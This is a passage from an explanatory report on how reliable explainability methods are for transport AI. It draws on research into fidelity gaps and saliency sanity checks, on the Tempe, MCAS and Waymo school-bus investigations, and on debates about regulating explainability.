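### Explanations that are less faithful for some groups

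An explanation can itself be biased if its fidelity is lower for some people than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this with

fidelity gap = max over groups j of [ F − Fⱼ ]

where F is the explanation's average fidelity for everyone and Fⱼ is its fidelity for group j. They used four datasets, on income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. On each, they trained a neural network and a simpler model called logistic regression, then explained both with LIME, SHAP, a decision tree and a generalised additive model.

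Fidelity for the worst-served group was up to 21.4 percentage points below average with LIME, and up to 13.5 points below with the decision trees and additive models. Both figures come from the neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, with the students grouped by race. Many other gaps were below two points. The group with the least faithful explanations was not always the smallest.

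SHAP had no gap when it used all the inputs, because its scores then add up to the model's output for every person. It had gaps too when the researchers limited it to fewer inputs, as people often do to make an explanation readable.

Such gaps matter because a surrogate can make a biased model look fair. Balagopalan and colleagues proved that the difference between two groups in the surrogate's decisions equals the difference in the original model's decisions plus the difference in the surrogate's average errors. Suppose a driving model brakes for 90% of adults and 70% of children, while its surrogate brakes for 88% of adults and 86% of children. The surrogate's average error is −2 points for adults and +16 for children, and this difference of −18 points shrinks the apparent gap from 20 points to 2. If 3% of the pedestrians are children, the surrogate could still agree with the model 97.6%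 of the time. An auditor who examined only the surrogate would conclude that the model brakes for children almost as often as for adults.

The researchers tried several ways to reduce the gaps. Giving more weight to cases that LIME's simple models got wrong reduced them for the neural networks on three of the four datasets. Training the decision trees on equal numbers of examples from each group did not consistently help and sometimes widened the gap. On the bar exam data, a fairer neural network cut the gap for trees from 7.4 to 0.8 points, but it did so by predicting a pass for over 99% of students, which is easy for a tree to imitate.

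They also simulated an admissions officer who relied on the model and its explanations. The larger the fidelity gap between men and women, the more the accuracy of the officer's decisions differed between the two groups. They took their assumptions about human behaviour from studies of other tasks, and they caution that only tests with real users could confirm the effect.

None of the four datasets concerns transport or contains images, so the size of any such gap in driving models is unknown. Measuring it would require labels for the people in the test scenes. Li and colleagues have published such labels, but they cover only 591 children, so it would be hard to estimate a surrogate's fidelity for children at night or in the rain.

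## Did explanations help when transport algorithms failed in service?

Investigators have worked out in some detail why a test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, why two airliners crashed, and why driverless taxis drove past stopped school buses. The public record does not show that they used attribution methods, surrogate models or counterfactual explanations in any of these inquiries. The evidence came mostly from logs, flight recorders and video.

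### Tempe: a pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The crash itself revealed the fault. The NTSB (National Transportation Safety Board), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, then reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs:

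| Seconds before impact | Label given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
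| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. It usually gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It gave an object labelled "other" no goal, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object that was standing still or about to travel along the next lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian. If it had done so consistently, it could have predicted her crossing from her speed.

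The software calculated 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent, then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared false alarms. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber had also limited the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds it would have had without the delay.

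Uber's engineers had chosen all these rules and could explain them without probing a neural network. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which covers the technical side of the crash, mentions no explainability method. Attribution might have helped explain why the software labelled the woman a vehicle, a question the report leaves open. But correcting that label would not have been enough, because the software would still have discarded the tracking history of any other object whose label kept changing.

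The NTSB also asked Uber what difference its later changes would have made. Uber ran the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018, which kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and no longer delayed braking. Uber reported that this version would have correctly labelled the pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and would have started braking with more than four seconds left. But this counterfactual test changed many things at once, so it doesn't show which change would have prevented the crash. To find out which changes were necessary, someone would have to reverse them separately and in combination.

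Much of what went wrong was outside the software. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators had occasionally met people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the danger was foreseeable. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. When a British research centre recreated the crash with a standard Volvo and a dummy, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

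### MCAS: readable rules that still caused crashes

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), part of the flight control software in Boeing's 737 MAX, can push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS is conventional software, so an engineer could read its logic in the code. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157.

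The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The day before the Lion Air crash, a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor. On the next flight, its false readings activated MCAS, and the pilots struggled to keep the nose up until an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised what was happening. The aircraft reached Jakarta, but crashed after taking off from there the next day. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy* reports that the flight recorder showed the automatic system repeatedly pushing the nose down, though investigators thought it was still too early to conclude that this had contributed to the crash.

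Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* attributes MCAS's repeated activation to a single condition in its code. After activating once, MCAS should have reset only when the measured angle fell below its threshold. Instead, it reset whenever the pilots corrected the aircraft's trim. The Lion Air pilots and MCAS undid each other's adjustments 24 times before the pilots lost control.

In safety engineers' terms, a technical fault in the sensor triggered a functional insufficiency in software that was running as written. Anyone who read the code could have found the reset condition and the dependence on one sensor, but to see the danger they would also have had to ask what would happen if the sensor was wrong and the pilots didn't react as Boeing expected. The committee's staff blamed faulty assumptions about pilots' responses, as well as design flaws and management failures at Boeing and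 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft. Readable models, which Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, make such what-if questions easier to answer once somebody has thought to ask them.

The repair dealt with false readings in general, whereas fitting a better sensor would have fixed only one aircraft. The FAA required new software to prevent mistaken activation of MCAS and an alert for when the two sensors disagree, according to its *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*. Leeham News reports that MCAS now switches off unless both sensors agree. A false reading from one sensor should therefore no longer activate MCAS, whatever its cause, though two sensors that were wrong in the same way still could.

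### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Drivers in all 50 US states must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, began investigating Waymo on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. In the incident that prompted the investigation, a Waymo car came out of a side street, passed close to students leaving a bus, and turned left around the front of it.

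Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 and described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers must file. The fault came from a combination of old and new software:

1. A car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do. Waymo had changed its method of prediction in a release dated 20 August 2025.
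3. With the new method, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. An older feature, designed to keep cars from obstructing such vehicles, then made the car drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove past it. Engineers identified the cause in October while analysing an increase in the number of buses passed. The form does not describe their method, which may have been attribution or simply reading the logged predictions. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over moving out of the way. It knew of no collisions related to the fault.

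The violations continued. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December. In the recall report, filed nine days later, Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's were not among those it had traced to this cause. Atlanta also had six cases, beginning in May according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The new prediction method can't explain any violations that happened before the August release.

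A later case had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. An explanation limited to the driving software would have missed the assistant's mistake.

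On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to determine whether the remedy had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes NHTSA's statement that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, 17 November 2025. The agency also wants to find out what caused these later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

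The update did not stop the cars from passing school buses, since most of the incidents happened after it. It may still have reduced the rate of violations. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query, so even a much lower rate could have produced most of the incidents.

### What a repair has to cover

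An explanation of one incident can be correct and still lead to an incomplete repair. Waymo identified a way in which its cars came to pass stopped buses and blocked it. The January case shows that they could reach the same result by another route. For the repair to hold, engineers would need to establish that

for every situation s in S: the car stays stopped

where S contains every encounter with a stopped, signalling bus within the operational design domain, including those in which the car asks a person for help. Replaying a recorded violation tests one member of S. Engineers could get closer by collecting all the violations, grouping them by cause and describing the conditions behind each group, much as HUDD and SEDE do for errors in image networks.

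Attribution would not have shown which part of the software to change. According to Waymo, the older feature and the new prediction method caused the behaviour only in combination, so a Shapley calculation would give each a value of one half. Waymo changed the priority of the older feature. The recall report doesn't say whether the prediction software still wrongly calculates that a stopped car is in the way. If the software still makes this error, it could affect the car's behaviour around other priority vehicles.

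Engineers also need to know how often the cars meet stopped school buses. If a fleet has n such encounters without a violation, they can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n, provided the encounters are independent and representative. If the old rate was one violation per 1,000 encounters, the fleet would need about 3,000 encounters without a violation to show that the rate had fallen. A few weeks without a violation would be weak evidence if the cars had met only a few hundred buses, or if the schools were closed.

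Sometimes a company can describe the dangerous condition before it has a full repair. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles and leaves the space for the cause blank. A heatmap highlighting the water would have looked reassuring, even though the car responded wrongly to the hazard it had detected. While Waymo worked on a permanent remedy, it restricted where and when its cars could drive when faster roads had a raised risk of flooding.

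Waymo took a similar approach to problems in construction zones. According to its NHTSA recall report, it stopped driving on freeways until engineers could find the root causes, then began updating the software on 16 June 2026 and began returning to freeways on 25 June. But in Austin, it had refused the school district's request to stop operating while students were getting on and off buses. Restricting the cars is a sensible precaution when engineers know where a failure happens but not yet why. The company loses some business, and the restriction protects people only if it covers all the dangerous situations.

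### Keeping the software as it was

To explain a decision, investigators need the software version that made it. In Tempe, the NTSB recorded the version as 2018.071.3p1. In the school bus case, NHTSA opened its investigation while the faulty release was still on the road, but did not send Waymo its detailed questions until 3 December. By then, Waymo had replaced the software in every affected car, so anyone who tested one in December would have been testing the repaired version.

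Comparing software versions from before and after a fault is also useful. By Waymo's account, its cars should wait for a school bus with the software from before August, sometimes drive on with the August release, and wait again with the November update. An investigator could check this by running the same recorded encounters through all three versions. The November update included other improvements for school buses, so testing whether the priority caused the fault would require a copy of the August release with only the priority changed.

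A copy of one learned model would not be enough for these tests. The school-bus fault depended on the older feature as well as the prediction method, and the January case depended on a message from a person. A complete record would include:

- the learned models and the ordinary code around them
- the maps, settings and sensor calibration in use at the time
- the raw sensor data and the software's intermediate results, such as labels and predicted paths
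- any exchange with a remote assistant

Investigators could build the Tempe timeline because they had the system's intermediate results, its explicit labels and predicted paths. An end-to-end planner may not produce these. Investigators would then have to rerun the model with altered inputs to learn as much, so preserving a working copy of it is even more important.

### How outsiders can examine the evidence

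In aviation, investigators can read a flight recorder from the wreckage. In the Tempe and Waymo cases, the companies held the logs and the software, and Waymo also owned all the cars. Outsiders had other evidence of what the cars did, such as video from school bus cameras, but it could not show what the software had calculated.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) shows how much a regulator can demand. NHTSA asked Waymo for the software version in each incident, the number of stopped school buses each car had encountered, and every relevant design change since March 2020. It also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before each violation until 30 seconds after it, with synchronised displays of the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users. If Waymo did not answer fully, it could be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139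 million.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks Waymo for "a brief explanation" of the decision-making behind each collision or possible violation. If the video and displays do not make the behaviour clear, Waymo has to supply further views of whatever influenced the decision. This is close to a legal demand for local explanations, but NHTSA does not specify a method or ask for a measure of fidelity, and Waymo writes the explanation itself. NHTSA also does not explicitly request a working copy of the software, which it could use to check the explanation.

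Trade secrets need not prevent such an inquiry. Waymo can send NHTSA a complete confidential version of its answers and a redacted one for the public. In the Tempe investigation, the NTSB's automation group consisted of one of its own investigators, Uber's chief of staff and a technical adviser from Volvo. This gave the NTSB access to people who understood the system, but it also relied on Uber to run the simulation that tested Uber's own repairs. In aviation, a treaty allows foreign experts to take part in investigations. Australia's transport safety bureau used it to appoint a representative to Indonesia's investigation of the Lion Air crash, according to the bureau's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

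A stricter arrangement could use the cryptographic fingerprints that the International Transport Forum suggested for explanation logs. A company would deposit a fingerprint of each software version with the regulator before release. After an incident, the company would run the archived version on its own premises in front of investigators, who would check it against the fingerprint and choose the scenes and alterations to test. The investigators could then use LIME or Kernel SHAP without seeing the code, though they would still need a way to check the company's simulator. With enough outputs, someone could also train a surrogate that reproduced part of the product, so the regulator would have to control who kept the results.

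## How far can a calculated explanation be trusted?

When investigators run LIME or Kernel SHAP on an archived driving model, the software returns a score for every input, whether or not the scores describe the model correctly. Since 2018, researchers have documented several ways explanations fail and have fixed some of them.

### Heatmaps that hardly depend on the model

One way to test a heatmap method is to destroy what the network has learned and check whether the heatmap changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned numbers in image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. In a separate test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess the label of a new image, so its heatmaps should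 differ from those of a properly trained network.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back to the image, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies its map by a Grad-CAM map. Both methods' maps hardly changed even when every number in the network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without learning from data. With these methods, an engineer might see a crisp outline of a stop sign regardless of what the classifier had learned.

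With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the scores lost any relation to the originals almost as soon as the randomisation began, but a bird in one test photograph remained recognisable in the map long afterwards. The bird stayed recognisable because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a white shape on a black background therefore always keeps its outline.

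*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images and the task. In its modified test, each image contains two objects and only one determines the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this version because its maps highlighted the right object. A failed test on one kind of image is therefore weak evidence about another, and engineers should run the test on the model and images they care about. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both randomisation tests to object detectors, which are closer to a vehicle's perception software than classifiers are. Some newer classifiers produce a heatmap as part of their own calculation, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that the maps from one such model changed greatly when its weights were random.

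Passing is only a minimum requirement. Plain gradients pass, yet they did not reliably reveal unsuspected shortcuts in the later X-ray experiments.

### Methods that disagree with each other

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The data scientists counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top inputs, put them in a different order, or gave the same input opposite signs. They did not mind differences in the scores themselves, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

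Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measurements. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of inputs in both top-k lists) / k

Suppose one method lists speed, distance and rain as the main reasons for a braking decision, and another lists distance, light level and speed. The lists share two of three inputs, so their feature agreement is 0.67. No input has the same position in both lists, so their rank agreement is zero. A study that applied measures like these to six explanation methods on four datasets found frequent disagreement across different types of model and data.

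Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. This would be worrying in a safety review, because an engineer could keep trying methods until one gave a reassuring result. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that someone can deliberately build a model whose explanations mislead.

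Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they may measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in the input, while SHAP compares the current output with an average, so a stop sign can have a gradient close to zero and a large Shapley value. An engineer who knows which measurement is relevant can discard the other.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more often. This could spare engineers some confusion, but it doesn't establish that the explanations are right. For example, two methods could agree but both fail to show that a model relies on the trees behind a stop sign.

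### A theorem about what scores cannot show

In general, a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the input would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the input doesn't matter, although engineers often assume both. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

The theorem covers methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, that have two properties. The first is local accuracy, which the paper calls completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline. The second is linearity, meaning that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score must depend only on that input's function.

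The theorem also needs two conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the engineer is asking about.
- The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple, piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually meet this condition.

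Now suppose the engineer wants to distinguish two behaviours inside the range, such as an output that rises with the input and one that falls. For any rule that uses only the scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability that the rule detects a falling output, and specificity is the probability that it detects a rising one. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule performs worst. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

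A score depends on the model's average output over the baseline, so changing the model far from the present input changes the score without affecting the behaviour nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues use this in their proof that a model can have any chosen score together with any chosen local behaviour. Two models with the same score can therefore behave in opposite ways near the same input.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Let f(x) = 2x² − x, let the present input be x = 1, and let the baseline be spread evenly from −1.5 to 1.5. The output is 1. Over the baseline, x² averages 0.75 and x averages zero, so the average output is 1.5. Every method with local accuracy must therefore give x a score of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Yet raising x to 1.1 increases the output to 1.32, so an engineer who took the negative score to mean that raising x would lower the output would be wrong. The score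 is correct as a comparison with the average, but it doesn't describe how the output changes near x = 1.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so explanations might be more reliable on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested how well explanation methods could predict whether raising an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing on both. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image test was harsh because it treated each pixel as a separate input, and engineers rarely need to know what a single pixel does.

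They propose defining the question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. In their experiments, they found the correct answer for each input by changing it to 20 nearby values and recording the outputs. Twenty runs are far fewer than LIME often needs, but the engineer has to know which input to test. Attribution scores can still suggest inputs to test, but a low score does not justify leaving an input out.

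### The same heatmap for two different answers

Rudin's paper on readable models includes a photograph of a Siberian husky with two heatmaps, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two heatmaps highlight nearly the same parts of the picture. The International Transport Forum used this example to argue for models that are explainable from the outset.

The same thing could easily happen with speed limits. If a classifier reads a "30" sign as "80", heatmaps for "80" and "30" should both highlight the digits. This reassures the engineer that the classifier relied on the right part of the sign, but it doesn't help find the mistake.

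A contrastive question, such as why the system chose "80" rather than "30", is more useful here. The engineer can subtract one map from the other, or search for the smallest realistic change to the image that would switch the label from "80" to "30". If removing a smudge from the left side of the 3 corrects the label, the engineer has found something to fix.

### How researchers test fidelity now

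Since nobody can look up the correct explanation of a neural network, researchers usually test fidelity by altering the image. If an explanation names a set of parts R, they can remove those parts or remove everything else:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness, because removing the important parts should lower the output. It should also have a low sufficiency score, because the important parts alone should nearly reproduce the output. But the two measures can conflict. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 0.90 for a pedestrian, and two methods each name one body part as the explanation:

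| Explanation | Output without this part | Output with this part alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Head | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The head is the better explanation when measured by comprehensiveness, but the legs are better when measured by sufficiency. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that such reversals can occur between any two of three established measures. These are comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity, which checks how well the scores predict changes in the output when the input is altered at random.

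They argue that the word "faithful" leaves several choices open, including which altered inputs to compare, which responses support the explanation, and how to combine the results. The intended use of the explanation has to justify these choices. Their example is the letter in which an American lender must state why it refused credit, but the argument also applies to crashes. Sufficiency is the better test for reproducing a failure, and comprehensiveness is better for finding out what would have prevented it.

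*Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the content used to replace a removed part can also change which attribution method comes out best. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, adds that results depend on the size of the altered regions and on whether researchers measure confidence in the predicted label or the correct one. A grey rectangle in a street scene is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may fall because the picture is strange rather than because something important is missing. The breast-scan study also describes attempts to fix this problem. Some researchers retrain the network on the altered images, and have found several attribution methods to be little better than a random ranking, but the retrained network is no longer the one in the vehicle. Others fill the gap with realistic content, which leaves the network unchanged.

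Some tests of explanations are too easy to pass. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a heatmap marking the whole image as important can get the best result on a common measure of lost confidence, because nothing is removed from the image. A blank map gets the best score for simplicity. Combining the measures penalises both maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes a similar problem with checking whether an explanation's scores add up to the model's output, since methods with local accuracy, such as SHAP, pass automatically.

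*AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for tabular data, finds that no method is best in every setting and recommends choosing by measured fidelity rather than reputation. For a safety review, it would also help to choose the fidelity test before seeing the results. Otherwise, a developer could choose among tests as freely as the data scientists chose among methods.

### What an update does to an explanation

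A new version of a model can be just as accurate as the old one and still need a different explanation. For example, a model that warns of ice may receive both the air temperature and the road temperature. The two usually rise and fall together, so the model can predict ice mainly from either one. Training it twice on the same data may produce one version that relies mainly on the air temperature and another that relies mainly on the road temperature.

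Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a general result about such cases, which they checked by computer. When inputs are strongly related in this way, no ranking of their importance can do all of the following:

- reflect what each model actually relies on
- stay the same when developers retrain the model
- put every pair of inputs in order

Suppose two models are equally good, but one relies more on the air temperature and the other more on the road temperature. An accurate ranking of the inputs would order the two temperatures differently for each model. A single ranking for both models must therefore misdescribe one of them or leave the two inputs tied.

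The difference between the scores can be large. In the researchers' idealised account of boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, the favoured input's score is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the favoured input's score is 5.3 times the other's, although the two are equally informative. Retraining changed the rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets surveyed.

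Caraker and colleagues recommend training at least 25 models and averaging their scores, which reduces reversals to under 1% and reports equally useful inputs as tied. Averaging is a good way to learn what the data support. But a car runs one model, and if its road thermometer fails, the engineer needs to know how much that model relied on it.

Unchanged scores after an update don't prove that a model's behaviour is unchanged, because Bilodeau and colleagues proved that two models can share the same scores and respond in opposite ways. Developers therefore have to repeat the direct tests as well as the explanations for every release. The International Transport Forum suggests that automated vehicles may need recertification when their hardware or software changes beyond a threshold. Changes below such a threshold could still invalidate an explanation, because retraining with only the random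 starting numbers changed can reverse a ranking.

### From one component to a whole vehicle

Most methods in this field explain a single model, but a vehicle combines models for perception, prediction and planning with ordinary code. The Forum states that authorities can't certify such a system by testing each element and adding up the results. Explanations of each element likewise can't be added up to explain the whole system.

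Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame out of ten, and the tracking software ignores an object until it has been detected in five consecutive frames. If the misses are independent, the detector will find the pedestrian in all five frames only 59% of the time. Explanations of the individual misses might point to minor causes, such as a shadow or a lamp post. The danger comes from the tracker's rule, which no heatmap of the detector would show. Similarly, in Tempe, the changing labels were dangerous because of how other code handled them.

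Updating one component can also make a correct explanation of another component misleading. The older Waymo feature still worked as described after the August 2025 release, but the new prediction software sometimes activated it beside a stopped school bus.

Engineers can reduce this problem by explaining the behaviour of the whole system, as in the simulations that removed obstacles from a track. They would still need the logs or component-level explanations to find the part to repair.

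### Should explainability be a requirement?

These failures bear on an older dispute about whether developers should have to make AI explainable. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) argues that a general requirement is misdirected because people demand explanations for decisions that can cause harm, whoever or whatever makes them. A parent asks a child to explain hitting a brother, but not dancing. Robbins therefore wants society to decide which decisions need explanations, rather than require them of AI as such.

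One of Robbins's examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Robbins thinks a rule banning it for lack of an explanation would do more harm than good, since operators are no worse off than before when it fails to alert them. He concedes in a note that operators might come to rely on it and miss cases they would otherwise have caught.

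Robbins argues that an explanation of a harmful decision is useful only if someone can tell acceptable reasons from unacceptable ones. But anyone who knows the acceptable reasons, he says, could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. He concludes that learned models should not make decisions that require explanations.

A pedestrian detector is a hard case for this argument. Its mistakes can kill, so by Robbins's own standard its decisions need explaining, and a learned model should not make them. But nobody can write rules about pixels that reliably identify pedestrians. The argument holds only if people who can recognise a bad reason can also write down all the good ones. An engineer can see that trees are a bad reason for the label "stop sign" without being able to program a definition of a stop sign that works in every light and at every angle.

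The argument is stronger for traffic rules. People can state exactly when a car must stay stopped for a school bus, so an explicit rule makes more sense than a learned behaviour that engineers later try to explain. Robbins is also right that explaining a system's reasons can fail to reveal unequal performance. He discusses a skin cancer classifier that works poorly on dark skin although it doesn't use skin colour as a reason. Pedestrian detection showed a similar gap between children and adults.

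Robbins treats explanations mainly as a way for people to accept or overrule a decision, but nobody in a driverless car has time to overrule an emergency manoeuvre. Explanations matter more in transport for preventing the next crash, and Robbins acknowledges that explaining why a self-driving car swerved into a barrier would help with this.

Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that complex software can be understood. People built it for a purpose and had some reason to think it would work, so others can examine the purpose, the design choices and the evidence. They can also measure its inputs, outputs and effects. Kroll warns that explanations of single outputs can become "just-so" stories, which make a wrong account more believable, especially since people tend to trust answers from machines. The written reasons that some driving models produce fit this description, because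 they have little effect on the planned path.

Kroll takes safety-critical engineering as a model. Aircraft designers begin with properties that must always hold. For example, moving a cockpit control must always move the corresponding surface. This leads to specific requirements, such as several actuators for each surface in case one fails. They then have to convince a sceptical expert, with a documented argument, that the finished system meets its goals.

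This approach would have suited MCAS. If Boeing's designers had required that no single false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly, checking the design against that requirement would have exposed its flaws without any attributions. The approach also makes it harder for a company to blame complexity. Kroll regards it as malpractice to deploy a system without adequate grounds for trusting it, and considers failure to make its behaviour reproducible a design choice.

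Design review works less well for the stop-sign classifier that relies on trees. The requirement is easy to state, but no design document would mention the trees, because no designer chose to rely on them. Kroll's answer is to keep measuring the system in the real world, but a heatmap could expose the fault before a car reached a treeless street. Kroll accepts that studying the design and explaining individual behaviours can support each other, and here the design review needs to be supplemented with such explanations.

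In *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, Cheon (2025) treats explicability as a prima facie duty, like the duties in medical ethics. It holds unless another duty gives a good enough reason to set it aside, as accuracy might in medical diagnosis or speed might in an emergency. Cheon also disputes Robbins's view that explanations are only for the person using the algorithm, arguing that the people affected need them too, so that any trust they place in the system is justified.

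Cheon concentrates on decisions that assess people, such as loans and parole, and mentions self-driving cars only in passing, but the idea fits emergency braking well. A car that has 1.2 seconds to avoid a collision should not use any of that time to calculate an explanation, so urgency outweighs the duty to explain at that moment. The developer must still record what investigators would need to calculate an explanation later.

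Accuracy can also outweigh the duty, but only if someone has measured the difference. If an opaque detector misses two pedestrians in 1,000 and a readable one misses five, the three extra misses per 1,000 are a strong reason to accept the opaque one. A developer who has never built or tested a readable detector can't make this argument.

Cheon adds that such a trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept it. Unlike a patient, who can consent to a diagnosis by an opaque model, a pedestrian has no chance to refuse before crossing in front of a driverless car. Cheon accepts that regulators may demand explanations on behalf of those affected, and it is hard to see who else could do this on public roads.

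## What do regulators and safety standards ask for?

The new UN rules for automated driving rely on recorded data, monitoring on the road, and a documented argument that the vehicle is safe. Published outlines of the rules do not mention explanations of individual decisions, but European proposals for aviation include explainability. The technical standards for road vehicles call for evidence of how a failure happens, which is harder to produce than a heatmap.

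### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum approved two sets of rules for systems that do all the driving themselves. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main duties of manufacturers:

- run an audited safety management system, meaning a set of procedures for managing safety throughout the system's life
- show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk
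- monitor the vehicles in service and report how they perform
- equip every vehicle to store safety-relevant data

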